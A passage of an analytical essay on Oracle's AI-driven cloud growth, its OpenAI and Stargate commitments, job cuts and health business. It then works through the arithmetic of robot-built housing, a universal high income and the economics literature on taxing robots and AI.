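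Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is shrinking somewhat. CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026) reports that contracts with other customers more than doubled in a year. This is consistent with subtracting OpenAI's $300 billion from both totals, which leaves $155 billion in August 2025 and $364 billion in August 2026. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle could try to rent the chips to somebody else. But OpenAI would probably run short of money only if demand for AI disappointed or cheap rival models drove prices down, and then other customers would pay less too.

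Oracle is building much of this capacity for Stargate, its venture with OpenAI and SoftBank. The site in Abilene, Texas, is furthest along. By September 2026 Oracle had handed over six of the site's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity, and OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model there. The next site, in Shackelford County, Texas, is to have about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

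Sites in New Mexico and Wisconsin are less certain. In New Mexico, Oracle wants to generate power on site with fuel cells. It still needed an air permit in September, and Bloomberg had reported delays to the pipeline that would supply the fuel cells with gas. In Wisconsin, the electricity is to come through the public grid, which requires agreeing plans with the utilities and the state regulator. Magouyrk said that a plan that needs every site to finish on time is a bad plan, but that construction was on track at both sites and neither would affect revenue before June 2027.

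Even so, the schedule is demanding. Oracle wants to add seven gigawatts by the end of May 2028, bringing its total to more than ten. That requires a little over one gigawatt a quarter, and Oracle delivered a record 0.85 gigawatts in the summer of 2026.

At the October conference Oracle announced that it would rent out Google's AI chips in its own cloud, as Dina also reports. Google competes with Oracle in cloud computing, but the deal gives Oracle a second major source of chips besides NVIDIA and gives customers a choice. Oracle and OpenAI also widened their partnership there. OpenAI already rented computing capacity from Oracle, and Oracle's business customers could already buy OpenAI's models, ChatGPT for work and the programming agent Codex through Oracle's online marketplace. Each company now has a direct interest in the other's sales. However, Oracle also offers models from Google, xAI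 and others, and would earn rent whichever of them was most successful.

### Job cuts

Oracle cut thousands of jobs in 2026 while it was building all this. According to capefearadvisors, the company approved a restructuring plan costing up to $2.1 billion and recorded $1.8 billion of it in the year to May, compared with $374 million of restructuring costs the year before. Severance pay normally makes up most of such costs. If Oracle paid an average of $100,000 per departing employee, $1.8 billion would cover 18,000 people, but that sum includes other costs, so the real number could be much lower.

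Oracle gave "the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions" as one of the reasons in its annual report. That could mean AI took over the work of the people who left. It could also mean Oracle needed cash for data centres and cut the staff it could most easily spare, or moved money from old products to new ones. A company has some reason to prefer the first explanation, particularly if it sells AI agents to companies that want to save on wages. Outsiders can't say how much each reason mattered without figures on which jobs went and what AI now does in their place.

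Oracle's accounts show that its job cuts saved too little to have paid for the data centres. In the summer quarter of 2026, Oracle spent $252 million less on sales and marketing than a year earlier, and $90 million less on research and development. At that rate, it would save about $1.4 billion over a full year, or 5% of what it spent on buildings and equipment in that one quarter.

The savings helped shareholders within months, whatever part AI played in them. Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, told analysts that lower operating costs had offset the expense of starting up new data centres and kept the operating margin, on the company's preferred measure, at about 42%. The people who lost their jobs got severance pay but no share of the later gains. Ellison's plan would make up for that with a tax and a universal income, but neither exists yet.

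### The health business

Oracle entered the hospital market in June 2022, when it paid about $28 billion for Cerner, one of the two largest suppliers of hospital records systems in the United States. It also took over Cerner's contract to replace the records system of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. In July 2022 the department's inspector general reported that the new software had sent thousands of doctors' orders to a queue that staff didn't know about, and that at least 149 patients had been harmed. The department halted the rollout in April 2023 and later planned to resume it in 2026.

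Cerner built that software before Oracle bought the company, and Ellison has since had much of it rewritten. But many hospitals had already begun to leave. KLAS Research, which tracks the market, found that Epic had about 42% of American acute-care hospitals in 2024 and was gaining more, while Oracle had about 23% and was losing hospitals.

Given those numbers, the keynote's pitch to Epic's customers makes commercial sense. A large hospital may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars replacing its records system, and one that has just installed Epic will not switch again soon. It might still buy AI modules from Oracle that work with Epic's records. Oracle would earn less than if the hospital used all its software, but it would gain a foothold and a connection to the hospital's data.

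Oracle released its new health suite, including a records system for cancer care, in September 2026. In its financial results that month, the company described the suite as a collection of AI agents that help staff diagnose and treat patients in every medical specialty, from general medicine to oncology and radiology. It promised better outcomes but offered no trial results. Software of this kind could plausibly save an oncologist time by putting a patient's scans, gene tests and past treatments in one place, but claiming that it could cure the patient goes much further.

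Mike Sicilia, the other chief executive, made a narrower claim on the September call. He said hospitals can now start using some of Oracle's complicated health software within months instead of years, because AI does much of the work of moving the data. Hospitals would notice quickly if that were false. A faster start also brings in revenue sooner, so this is one of the clearer ways AI already earns Oracle money.

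Health is nonetheless a small part of Oracle, though the company doesn't publish separate figures for it. Cerner's revenue was about $5.8 billion in 2021, its last full year before Oracle bought it, and Oracle now earns more than that from renting out computing in a single quarter. Oracle's cloud applications, which include the health products, grew by 10% in the year to August, while cloud infrastructure grew by 121%. With or without progress against cancer, Oracle would do very well if AI companies kept renting chips, and could be in serious trouble if OpenAI couldn't pay.

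Drug companies have used Oracle's software to run clinical trials since long before it bought Cerner, and Cerner's hospital records now allow Oracle to help find patients for those trials. A program can search the records for people with the right tumour type, stage and previous treatment, and alert their doctors to an open trial. Oracle could then charge the drug company for the search and the hospital for the records system.

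In October 2026 Oracle signed a non-binding agreement with AstraZeneca, a British-Swedish drug maker whose largest source of revenue is cancer drugs, to work on recruiting patients for trials. Either company can drop the agreement without penalty. A drug maker of that size would be unlikely to sign if it thought the idea was worthless, but a firm order would have been much stronger evidence that the product works.

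There is a good scientific case for the African trial network that Ellison mentioned briefly in the keynote. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but hosts only a few per cent of its clinical trials, so doctors often know little about how a new drug works in African patients. Trials there would help fill that gap and give some patients early access to treatment. They would also bring Oracle new hospitals and data.

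### The Ellison Institute of Technology

Ellison funded cancer research long before he had hospital software to sell. In 2016 he gave the University of Southern California $200 million for a new cancer research centre under the oncologist David Agus. The centre later became independent of the university and grew into the Ellison Institute of Technology, which is now building its main campus in Oxford. In December 2024 the institute announced an alliance with the University of Oxford, with at least £130 million for joint research. The institute also works on food, energy and government, and it plans to include a clinic for cancer treatment and preventive care on the campus.

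Ellison wants the institute to turn discoveries into profitable companies and products, and it uses Oracle's cloud for its computing. So he also has a financial interest here, but it hardly explains his behaviour. He is in his eighties and has well over $100 billion, so he does not need a cancer clinic to get richer, and he could have sold hospital software without one. The institute is fairly good evidence that he means what he says about cancer.

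It is much weaker evidence for his dates. The Oxford campus is due to open in 2027. Its scientists would then have about four years before his first deadline, and nine before his second, to discover a treatment and test it in patients.

### A tax on Oracle's own customers

The machine-labour tax Ellison wants, by contrast, goes against his commercial interest. OpenAI and the other companies that rent Oracle's computers produce the kind of value he wants governments to tax. A 10% tax on rented AI computing, for example, would come to $6 billion a year on the $60 billion a year that OpenAI has reportedly promised Oracle. OpenAI could try to pass the tax on to its users or demand a lower price from Oracle, and either way the market for computing would probably grow more slowly.

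Oracle's accounts also illustrate why he thinks such a tax may be needed. An unmarried American who earns $100,000 a year generates about $28,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, counting the employer's share. If Oracle replaced that person with software that cost nothing to run, its pre-tax profit would rise by about $108,000. At the 15.1% tax rate in its latest quarterly accounts, Oracle would pay about $16,000 in tax on that increase. The government would lose about $12,000 a year, not counting any tax on shareholders' gains or any benefits paid to the displaced worker.

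Ellison deserves limited credit for recommending a tax that Oracle and its largest customer might have to pay. He named no rate and endorsed no bill, and a general promise to share the gains may also make voters less hostile to data centres. The cost to Oracle would depend on the tax's design, since a tax on chips or computing would hit it directly, while a general sales tax would fall mostly on other people.

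## The arithmetic of cheaper goods and a high income for all

Ellison's economic forecast depends on how far the price of a house would fall if robots replaced builders, and on what tax rate would pay for a high income for everyone. Both can be calculated with only multiplication and division, but he left out most of the numbers.

### The house

The house example that Or-El recorded, with labour at 80% of the cost, yields an 80% saving only if the robots cost nothing. The general formula is:

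fall in cost = labour share × (1 − robots' cost ÷ cost of the labour they replace)

If robots cost a quarter as much as the workers they replace, the price of a house that is 80% labour falls by 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. A $500,000 house with $400,000 of labour would then need $100,000 of robot work and the same $100,000 of materials, for a total of $200,000. If the robots cost as much as the workers, the house would be no cheaper.

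Nobody knows what construction robots will cost, but suppose one costs $100,000, lasts five years and works 4,000 hours a year, about twice as many as a person. That comes to $5 an hour before electricity, repairs and supervision. If a builder costs $40 an hour and the robot takes twice as long to do the same job, the firm spends $10 on the robot for every $40 of labour it replaces. Faster robots, or robots built by other robots, would lower the cost further.

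The labour share of 80% is harder to defend. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a US trade body, surveys builders about the costs that make up the price of a typical new house. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025) reports an average price of $665,298, of which construction made up 64.4%, the highest share since the surveys began in 1998. NAHB's *Top Posts* (2025) still described this survey as the latest in December 2025.

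Lynch does not split construction costs into labour and materials. *Building Costs and House Prices* (Potter and Syverson, 2025) does so for US building costs between 2010 and 2024, using data from RSMeans, a company that supplies cost estimates to builders. It puts installation, which is mostly the pay of contractors and their crews, at 43% and materials at 57%. The table applies that split to Lynch's construction costs, after taking out permits, utility charges and design.

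| Part of the price of a new house | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished plot of land | $91,000 | 14% |
| Labour on site (estimate) | $173,000 | 26% |
| Materials (estimate) | $229,000 | 34% |
| Permits, utility charges and design | $27,000 | 4% |
| Overheads, finance, marketing and sales commission | $73,000 | 11% |
| Builder's profit | $73,000 | 11% |

By this estimate, free robots on the building site would cut the price by 26%. Robots that cost a quarter as much as the workers would cut it by 19%, to about $536,000. The estimate is rough, because NAHB got usable answers from only 41 of the 4,000 builders it wrote to, and it gave a small firm that builds a few expensive houses as much weight as a large one. But site labour's share of the price would have to be about three times the estimate for free robots to cut the price by 80%.

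The best defence of Ellison's figure is that people make the materials too. Part of the price of a brick goes to the people who dug the clay, fired the kiln and drove the lorry, and their employers also bought things that other people had made. Suppose three fifths of what builders spend on materials eventually becomes wages. Labour then makes up 43% plus 0.6 × 57%, or 77%, of the building's cost, which is close to 80%.

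Valentinyi and Herrendorf, in *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sectoral Level*, also find that construction depends unusually heavily on labour. In their US figures, capital's share of income in agriculture is more than twice that in construction and more than 50% above that in the whole economy. If capital gets a third of all income, these ratios imply that it gets roughly a quarter in construction and labour gets about three quarters.

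For this defence to work, though, robots have to run the quarries, sawmills, window factories and delivery lorries as well as build the houses, at a quarter of today's labour cost. The price of Lynch's average house would then fall by about 35%, to roughly $433,000. Land and profit together make up almost a quarter of the price, so it could not fall by 80% if both stayed the same. Profit would probably shrink, since a builder with less money tied up in each house can accept a smaller profit.

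### Who gets the saving when land is scarce

Robots cannot make more land where people want to live, and they could make the existing land more expensive. In a hypothetical town that permits 100 new houses a year, 100 buyers are willing to pay $665,000 each. If robots cut the cost of building each house by $130,000, builders bid against one another for the 100 plots until the price of a plot rises from $91,000 to about $221,000. Buyers still pay $665,000, and the whole saving goes to the landowners.

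If a town permits building on every surrounding field, a landowner who asks for $221,000 loses the sale to a neighboring farmer who asks for less. Builders then compete for buyers instead of plots, and the price of a house falls by most of the $130,000.

American house prices have not followed building costs closely. Potter and Syverson found that prices had grown over 60% more than building costs since 1975. Across 178 cities, differences in the growth of building costs explained only 2% of the differences in the growth of house prices between 2020 and 2024. New houses in Miami sold in 2024 for 98% more per square foot than local building costs would predict, while those in Chicago sold for 48% less. Potter and Syverson suggest that tighter restrictions on building in popular areas may be one reason.

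Cheaper building could still affect prices. Building costs rose at similar rates in most of those cities, and small differences in cost can't explain large differences in price. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a 60% fall would do. When Potter and Syverson compared the price per square foot of new houses only, building costs explained 59% of the differences between cities.

Robots would therefore probably make houses cheaper where land is plentiful, but do much less for buyers in cities such as San Francisco, where housing is most expensive. Cheap robots could help there by lowering the cost of tall buildings, so that more homes share each plot, but only if the city permits the buildings. Land also makes up much more of the price of an older house in a big city than of a typical new house. Wherever prices fell, existing homeowners would lose some of their wealth.

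### The tax rate

The tax rate that a universal high income requires is:

tax rate = payment × number of recipients ÷ tax base

Paying $50,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost the government $13.5 trillion a year. As a stand-in for the value that robots produce, we can use all capital income, meaning everything in national income that does not go to workers. If capital gets 40% of a $31 trillion economy, that income is $12.4 trillion, and the government would have to tax it at 109% to fund the payments, which is impossible.

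The economy is now somewhat larger. According to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), corporate earnings reached $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Since that was 13.37% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, GDP was about $33.1 trillion. Capital's 40% share is then $13.2 trillion, and the rate is 102%.

If the economy doubles and capital's share rises to 70%, the base grows to $46.3 trillion and the rate drops to 29%. The rate is 31% if the calculation starts from the older $31 trillion figure. The table gives the rates for smaller and larger payments.

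| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Rate today | Economy doubled, capital share 40% | Economy doubled, capital share 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 25% | 12% | 7% |
| $25,000 | $6.8 trillion | 51% | 26% | 15% |
| $50,000 | $13.5 trillion | 102% | 51% | 29% |
| $75,000 | $20.3 trillion | 153% | 77% | 44% |

So a basic income of $1,000 a month is already possible on paper, but a high income is not. A 29% tax is well within the range that governments charge on other income, though that doesn't settle whether they could collect it from capital or whether they should.

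The economy's output has to double after inflation. In the second quarter of 2026, the August estimate from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA (2026), put growth at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars but 1.5% after inflation. At 8% a year, the economy would double in dollars in nine years, but $50,000 would buy much less by then. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put third-quarter growth after inflation at an annual rate of 4.3%, which would double output in about 16 years if it continued. Doubling in ten years would take 7.2% a year. No country as rich as the United States has sustained that rate for a decade in peacetime, though none has had machines that could do most kinds of work.

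The payment also has to stay at $50,000 while GDP per adult doubles, so that it falls from about 41% of GDP per adult to about 20%. Many people would be content with an income that is comfortable by 2026 standards. But if voters wanted the payment to keep pace and it rose to $100,000, the rate would be 58% instead of 29%. If the payment grows with the economy, only the rise in capital's share lowers the rate.

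A large cash income could replace roughly $2 trillion a year that the federal government spends on Social Security pensions, food aid and other payments. Subtracting all of it lowers the bill to $11.5 trillion, and the rate to 87% in today's economy or 25% in the richer one. Health insurance is harder to replace with cash, because one serious illness can cost more than $50,000.

Ellison wants the new tax to replace taxes on human work, which bring the federal government about $3.5 trillion a year. Without them, the government would need $15 trillion from the new tax, and the rate would be 114% in today's economy and 32% in the richer one. But it could keep taxing wages and hold the rate in the richer economy at 25%, because total wages would not fall even though all the growth would go to capital. Workers would get 30% of $66 trillion, or about $20 trillion, which is what they get today from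 60% of $33 trillion.

The more serious problem is that much of this capital income isn't available to spend. About a sixth of GDP goes to replacing buildings and machines that wear out, and if the government took that money, there would soon be fewer robots to tax. Excluding it leaves $7.7 trillion to tax today, and a $50,000 payment would require a tax rate of 175%, before any adjustment for benefits or wage taxes. In the richer economy, the required rate rises from 29% to 38%, and further if AI chips wear out faster than today's buildings and machines. Capital income also includes the rent that statisticians count homeowners as paying themselves, which produces no cash. Corporate earnings, at $4.42 trillion, are closer to what most people imagine when they hear of taxing the robots' owners. If the government took all of those earnings, each adult would get about $16,400.

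These figures are for one rich country. Paying the same $50,000 to each of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults would cost $290 trillion, more than twice what the world produces in a year.

### Falling prices and the size of the payment

Falling prices reduce the cash that a high income requires. If every price fell by half, $25,000 would buy what $50,000 buys now, and the cost of giving every American adult that purchasing power would drop from $13.5 trillion to $6.8 trillion.

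But companies would also take in fewer dollars per item sold. Suppose the economy produces twice as much and every price falls by half. GDP in dollars stays at $33.1 trillion, and 70% of it is $23.1 trillion. A $25,000 payment then requires a 29% tax, the same rate as in the table for a $50,000 payment at stable prices. The doubling of production already accounts for the cheaper goods, so cutting the payment as well to claim an even lower rate would count them twice.

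An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post on Musk's version of the idea proposes that when AI makes a product cheaper, the government should raise value-added tax, a tax on sales, by the same amount. Prices would stay the same, and the proceeds would top up the incomes of people who earn little. The government would also set aside 75% of any unexpected growth in revenue from taxes on profits and capital gains. According to the article, "the math works", and a simulation shows that these measures could give everyone a lower-middle-class income.

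The proposal is coherent, but it funds the high income by giving up the cheaper goods. If robots cut the cost of Ellison's $500,000 house to $200,000, they save $300,000. That saving can go to the buyer as a lower price, or the government can tax it and pay it out in cash, which leaves the price at $500,000. Cash would do more for people too poor to buy a house, and a lower price would do more for those about to buy one. The government can also tax only part of the saving, but then both the price cut and the cash payments are smaller.

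The article's top-up is a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a person's earnings rise. If the payment starts at $50,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $40,000 receives $30,000, and someone who earns $100,000 receives nothing. This costs the government much less than paying everyone. But people who earn less than $100,000 lose half of every extra dollar they earn, on top of ordinary taxes, and the payment is no longer universal in the sense Ellison seems to mean.

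A general fall in prices also hides large differences between products. Suppose a person spends half of a $50,000 income on things that robots and AI can make, and the other half on rent and services that still need people. If the things made by robots and AI become 60% cheaper, the same standard of living costs $35,000, a saving of 30%. If rent and services also rise by 20%, it costs $40,000. The government would then still need 80% of the original $50,000 to fund that standard of living, even if the machines were as good as Ellison expects.

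Services that need people can become more expensive even when nobody gets worse at providing them. The economist William Baumol explained this in the 1960s with the example of a string quartet, which still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Schubert's day. As other industries become more productive and pay more, musicians' pay has to rise too, or they leave. The same applies to nursery staff and carers for the very old, wherever families insist on a human.

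AI could reverse this effect. If it put millions of office workers out of a job, many of them would compete for the remaining work, and carers' pay might fall. But a universal high income would tend to raise their pay, since few people already receiving $50,000 a year would take a night shift in a nursing home unless it paid very well. AI may also do some of this work. A good AI tutor or medical adviser could be nearly free, even as an hour with a human teacher or nurse became more expensive.

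Rent is likely to be the hardest expense to reduce, because tenants with bigger incomes would bid against one another for the same flats and landlords would collect part of the payment. But many tenants live in expensive cities because of their jobs, and those who no longer needed to work could move to towns with empty houses and still receive the same payment.

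## Economic theory on taxing machines instead of workers

A tax on machines changes how many machines companies buy, so the tax base is less fixed than it looks in simple arithmetic. Economists have studied this problem for more than fifty years and, contrary to Ellison's proposal, usually advise governments to tax what people earn or spend rather than the equipment companies use. Some economists have found reasons to tax robots, but they recommend low rates, and most of their reasons apply only if there are still workers whose wages the tax can protect.

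### The case against taxing what companies use

In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain assumptions, a government should not tax intermediate goods, the goods that companies use to make other goods. The result holds even if all the government's other taxes do some harm. As Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles point out in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017), a robot is an intermediate good, so the theorem seems to rule out a robot tax.

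A hypothetical laundry sells $1 million of services a year to households. It spends $300,000 on rent, soap and power and employs ten people at $50,000 each, which leaves a profit of $200,000. Four robots could do all the work for $100,000 a year each, including repairs and interest. They would save $100,000, and if the ten workers found other jobs at similar pay, society would be richer by that amount. If the government charged $30,000 a year per robot, the robots would cost $520,000, so the laundry would keep its workers. The tax would raise nothing, and the $100,000 saving would be lost. If the government instead taxed the laundry's sales to households, the laundry would buy the robots and there would be $100,000 more to share out.

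Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that a government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of work. Such a government could help laundry workers by taxing them less than office workers on the same income, so it would not need to interfere with the laundry's choice of equipment. They also assumed that companies make no profit beyond a normal return, or that the government takes all of the excess.

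Real income taxes depend mostly on how much people earn and hardly at all on their occupation, so the assumption about tax rates does not hold. That alone does not justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that a government with only an ordinary income tax should still avoid distorting production if workers differ only in how much they get done in an hour. In that case, a robot tax could not change workers' relative pay. The case for a robot tax depends on there being different kinds of workers, some of whom robots replace and some of whom robots help.

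### Three taxes on one laundry

The table shows what a levy per robot, a profits tax and a consumption tax would each raise from the laundry if the government imposed no other tax on it.

| Tax | Revenue with ten workers | Revenue with four robots | Does the laundry automate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per robot | $0 | $40,000 | Yes |
| $30,000 per robot | $0 | $120,000 | No |
| 25% of profit | $50,000 | $75,000 | Yes |
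| 20% of sales to households | $200,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

Only the levy can change the laundry's decision. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows algebraically why the profits tax cannot. A company that pays a share *t* of its profit *π* keeps (1 − *t*)*π*, and the number of robots that maximizes *π* also maximizes (1 − *t*)*π*. At a 25% tax, the laundry keeps $150,000 with workers and $225,000 with robots. It would still keep more with robots at 50% or 90%.

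A profits tax is better suited to raising money from automation than to slowing it down. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who think companies automate too much. A company that lays off its staff saves all of their wages, but other companies bear most of the loss when those people spend less. A levy on each machine could make the company take that loss into account, but a profits tax could not.

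The profits tax is neutral only if the laundry can deduct the whole cost of its robots. If it could deduct only $300,000 of the $400,000, a 60% tax would leave it with $80,000 if it used workers and $60,000 if it used robots, so it would not automate.

The consumption tax raises the same amount either way, because households spend the same amount on laundry. If competition forced the laundry to pass its $100,000 saving on to customers, its sales would fall to $900,000 and the tax to $180,000. But households could spend that $100,000 on other things, which the government would also tax.

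Suppose the ten workers had been paying a quarter of their wages in tax, or $125,000. If they never work again, the profits tax replaces only $25,000 of that, not counting whatever tax the robots' maker pays. A levy meant to recover all $125,000 would raise the cost of the robots to $525,000, more than the $500,000 wage bill, so the laundry would keep its staff. The government would keep its revenue, but the laundry's costs wouldn't fall. Ellison wants machines both to make goods much cheaper and to fund everyone's income, so a levy on each machine is a poor fit for his plan unless the machines are far cheaper than the workers.

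### What a robot tax can do for wages

Guerreiro and colleagues model two kinds of workers, routine and non-routine. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers, such as engineers, more productive, so cheaper robots widen the pay gap between them. In the model, the government can see what people earn, but not how hard they work or what they could earn if they tried.

That limits how much an income tax can do. If a routine worker earns $800 a week for 40 hours at $20, an engineer on $50 an hour can earn the same in 16 hours. A generous benefit for everybody earning $800 would tempt engineers to work two days a week and collect it. With a robot tax, companies buy fewer robots and compete harder for routine workers. If the two wages move to $22 and $46, the engineer needs more than 17 hours to earn $800, so the benefit is a little less tempting and the government can afford to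 make it a little larger. The best tax balances this gain against the waste of using people where robots would be cheaper.

In the fuller version of their model, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later, while robots get steadily cheaper. With figures chosen to match the US economy, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. The best rate is zero after that, because the workers who chose their occupations before the policy began have retired. Younger people can still train for work that robots don't do, and keeping wages for routine work higher would discourage them. In a summary for VoxEU, the three economists justify the temporary tax by the speed of automation, since many earlier changes were slow enough for parents to keep their jobs while their children adapted.

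A government would find it hard to stop taxing robots on schedule. In the fourth decade, some routine workers will again be too old to retrain, and the government would be tempted to tax robots to help them. If young people expect that, fewer of them will train for other work. The zero rate is therefore best only if the government can commit to it.

It also depends on workers having something to train for. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast their result with a 2014 model by Slavík and Yazici, in which workers cannot choose their skills and technology doesn't improve. In that model, the best tax on equipment starts high, rises and never ends. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka extend the model to AI in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) and find that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people who do mental work start to consider manual jobs. If Ellison is right that machines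 will do nearly everything, retraining is a weak reason to expect the tax to end.

Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, allow for many kinds of workers. Their formulas for the best tax use only a few measurable quantities, most importantly how robots have changed pay at different wage levels, and don't require a model of the whole economy. According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the best tax is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning had thought it might be much higher, because robots increase inequality.

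Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax can fall as automation increases, even while inequality grows. The tax is meant to prevent the extra inequality that one more robot would cause. When robots already do most of the work they can do, discouraging one more may change wages very little. Their model has no generations, so it does not show what should happen when today's workers retire.

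It is uncertain even whether robots should be taxed or subsidised. Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) studies three groups: office and professional workers, routine workers, and manual workers such as cleaners, whose jobs are hard to automate. Routine workers tend to be in the middle of the pay scale. A robot tax that raises their wages brings them closer to the professionals but further ahead of the manual workers, so it can reduce inequality or increase it. Thuemmel finds that the government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper. In the paper's 2018 version, the best tax instead became negligible as robots got cheaper.

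In both versions, a government that sets its income tax well gains almost nothing more by taxing robots differently from other equipment. Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026) find in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* that the best robot tax is zero, because the loss of investment outweighs the gain in equality.

None of these taxes could pay for a universal high income. If American companies spent $1 trillion a year on robots, a 7% tax would raise $70 billion, or about $260 for each adult. These economists were looking for ways to narrow pay gaps rather than raise revenue.

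### The gap between taxes on labour and on machines

Some economists favour taxing automation because they think the tax system already encourages too much of it. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the United States taxes labour too heavily compared with capital. According to Brown, writing for MIT's business school, they estimate that the tax rate on labour averaged about 25% over several decades, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from about 15% in the 1990s to 5% in the 2000s and 2010s.

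At a 25% tax, the laundry's ten workers cost $500,000 but take home $375,000. Suppose they would do the job for $375,000 without the tax and have no better job to go to. Their time is then worth less than the $400,000 the robots cost, so it would be cheaper for society to keep them, and the laundry buys the robots only because of the tax on wages. *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, a Tax Foundation critique of this work, gives self-checkout machines as an example of the kind of technology Acemoglu and colleagues have in mind, which displaces workers and adds little to productivity.

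Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. If that mix is politically impossible, smaller reforms could raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and an extra tax on automation would then help too. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* describes one obvious fix as limiting bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment at once instead of over its useful life. By these estimates, the tax bias has a real but minor influence on how income is divided, since correcting all of it would move less than 1% of national income back to workers.

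Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, disputes that the gap exists. Michel, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that deducting a machine's cost immediately treats it the same as wages, which companies also deduct immediately. For example, if a company taxed at 21% buys a $100,000 machine, the deduction saves it $21,000, so the machine costs it $79,000. A year later the machine has earned $110,000, which leaves $86,900 after tax. That is 10% more than $79,000, the same return as before tax, so the tax has not reduced the company's ordinary return.

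Acemoglu and colleagues would count that as a very low tax on capital. Michel calls it neutral and points out that shareholders pay tax as well. A company pays 21% on its profit, and a rich shareholder pays up to 23.8% on what remains, for a combined rate of about 40%. But the 40% applies to profits beyond the ordinary return, and only if the owner receives dividends or sells the shares. The 5% is an average that includes ordinary returns on ordinary equipment. Much of the dispute is about which rate to compare with a tax on wages.

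Michel also argues that workers bear the payroll tax through lower pay, so the tax doesn't make them more expensive to hire. This is more convincing for an engineer than for a minimum-wage worker, whose employer can't legally cut their pay.

If labour is taxed more than capital, automation should also weaken public finances. Bill Gates made a version of this argument when he proposed taxing robots to replace the taxes paid by the workers they displace. Guerreiro and colleagues reply that automation makes the whole economy larger, so total tax revenue goes up anyway.

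Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, find some truth in both positions. If a country taxes labour at 35% and capital at 20%, and 5% of national income moves from workers to owners, revenue falls by 15% of that amount, or 0.75% of national income. In their main scenario for the European Union, AI takes over a further 5% of tasks in private companies and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. Tax revenue rises, but more slowly than the economy. The deficit grows by nearly 1% of GDP if governments expand health care and schools as fast as people want, but shrinks by 1.5% of GDP if they keep public services at today's level.

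Automation on that scale would bring in enough money for a welfare state to keep providing its current services, but not all the extra services people would ask for as they got richer. A high income for everyone would cost far more than either.

### When wages have nearly vanished

A tax meant to raise routine workers' pay has no purpose in an economy with hardly any paid work. Ellison seems to have such an economy in mind. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how a government should raise money in it.

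They first show how quickly the tax on wages would stop working. If capital's share of income is *α*, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when tax rises, the most a labour tax can raise as a share of output is:

maximum revenue = (1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

If *ε* is 0.5 and capital gets 70% of income, a tax on wages can raise at most 26% of output. That is roughly what all American taxes together raise today, but the government would have to tax wages at 87% to get it. If capital gets 95%, the maximum is below 5%.

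Korinek and Lockwood recommend a tax on consumption instead. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax makes a $100 basket of goods cost $125, so every dollar buys a fifth less, whether it came from wages or existing wealth. Once wages disappear, the consumption tax is in effect a one-time tax on wealth.

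Unlike a tax on capital income, a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving. Someone who invests $100 at 5% has $432 after thirty years. If the government takes 30% of the return each year, the saver has only $281, or 35% less. The longer people save, the larger the share they lose, so they save less and companies have less money for robots. A constant consumption tax takes the same fraction of spending this year as in thirty years, so it doesn't affect the choice between spending now and spending later.

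One objection to a consumption tax is that the rich spend only a small part of their income. An owner with $160 billion who spends $200 million a year would pay $50 million under a 25% tax, or 0.03% of the fortune. Korinek and Lockwood reply that the rest will be taxed at the same rate whenever somebody spends it. The payments to the public also make the system much fairer than the tax alone. If everyone gets $10,000 a year, a person who spends $20,000 before tax pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $5,000 ahead, while one who spends $200,000 pays $50,000, which is $40,000 more than they receive.

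People avoid high consumption taxes by paying in cash or by doing the work at home. If the tax on laundry were 100%, for example, many families would buy a robot and wash their own shirts. Korinek and Lockwood find that where such avoidance limits how high consumption taxes can go, some tax on capital income becomes worthwhile, even though it discourages saving.

They would treat a robot differently depending on who uses it. If a robot cleans a family's home, the government should tax the cleaning service. If it lays bricks for a builder, the government should tax the finished house but not the robot. This is probably the best version of Ellison's idea, because the value that robots produce ends up in the prices of things people buy, and taxing those purchases doesn't discourage builders from using robots. The United States has no national tax of this kind, though most states have sales taxes.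 Most other rich countries have a value-added tax (VAT), which refunds the tax that businesses pay on their supplies.

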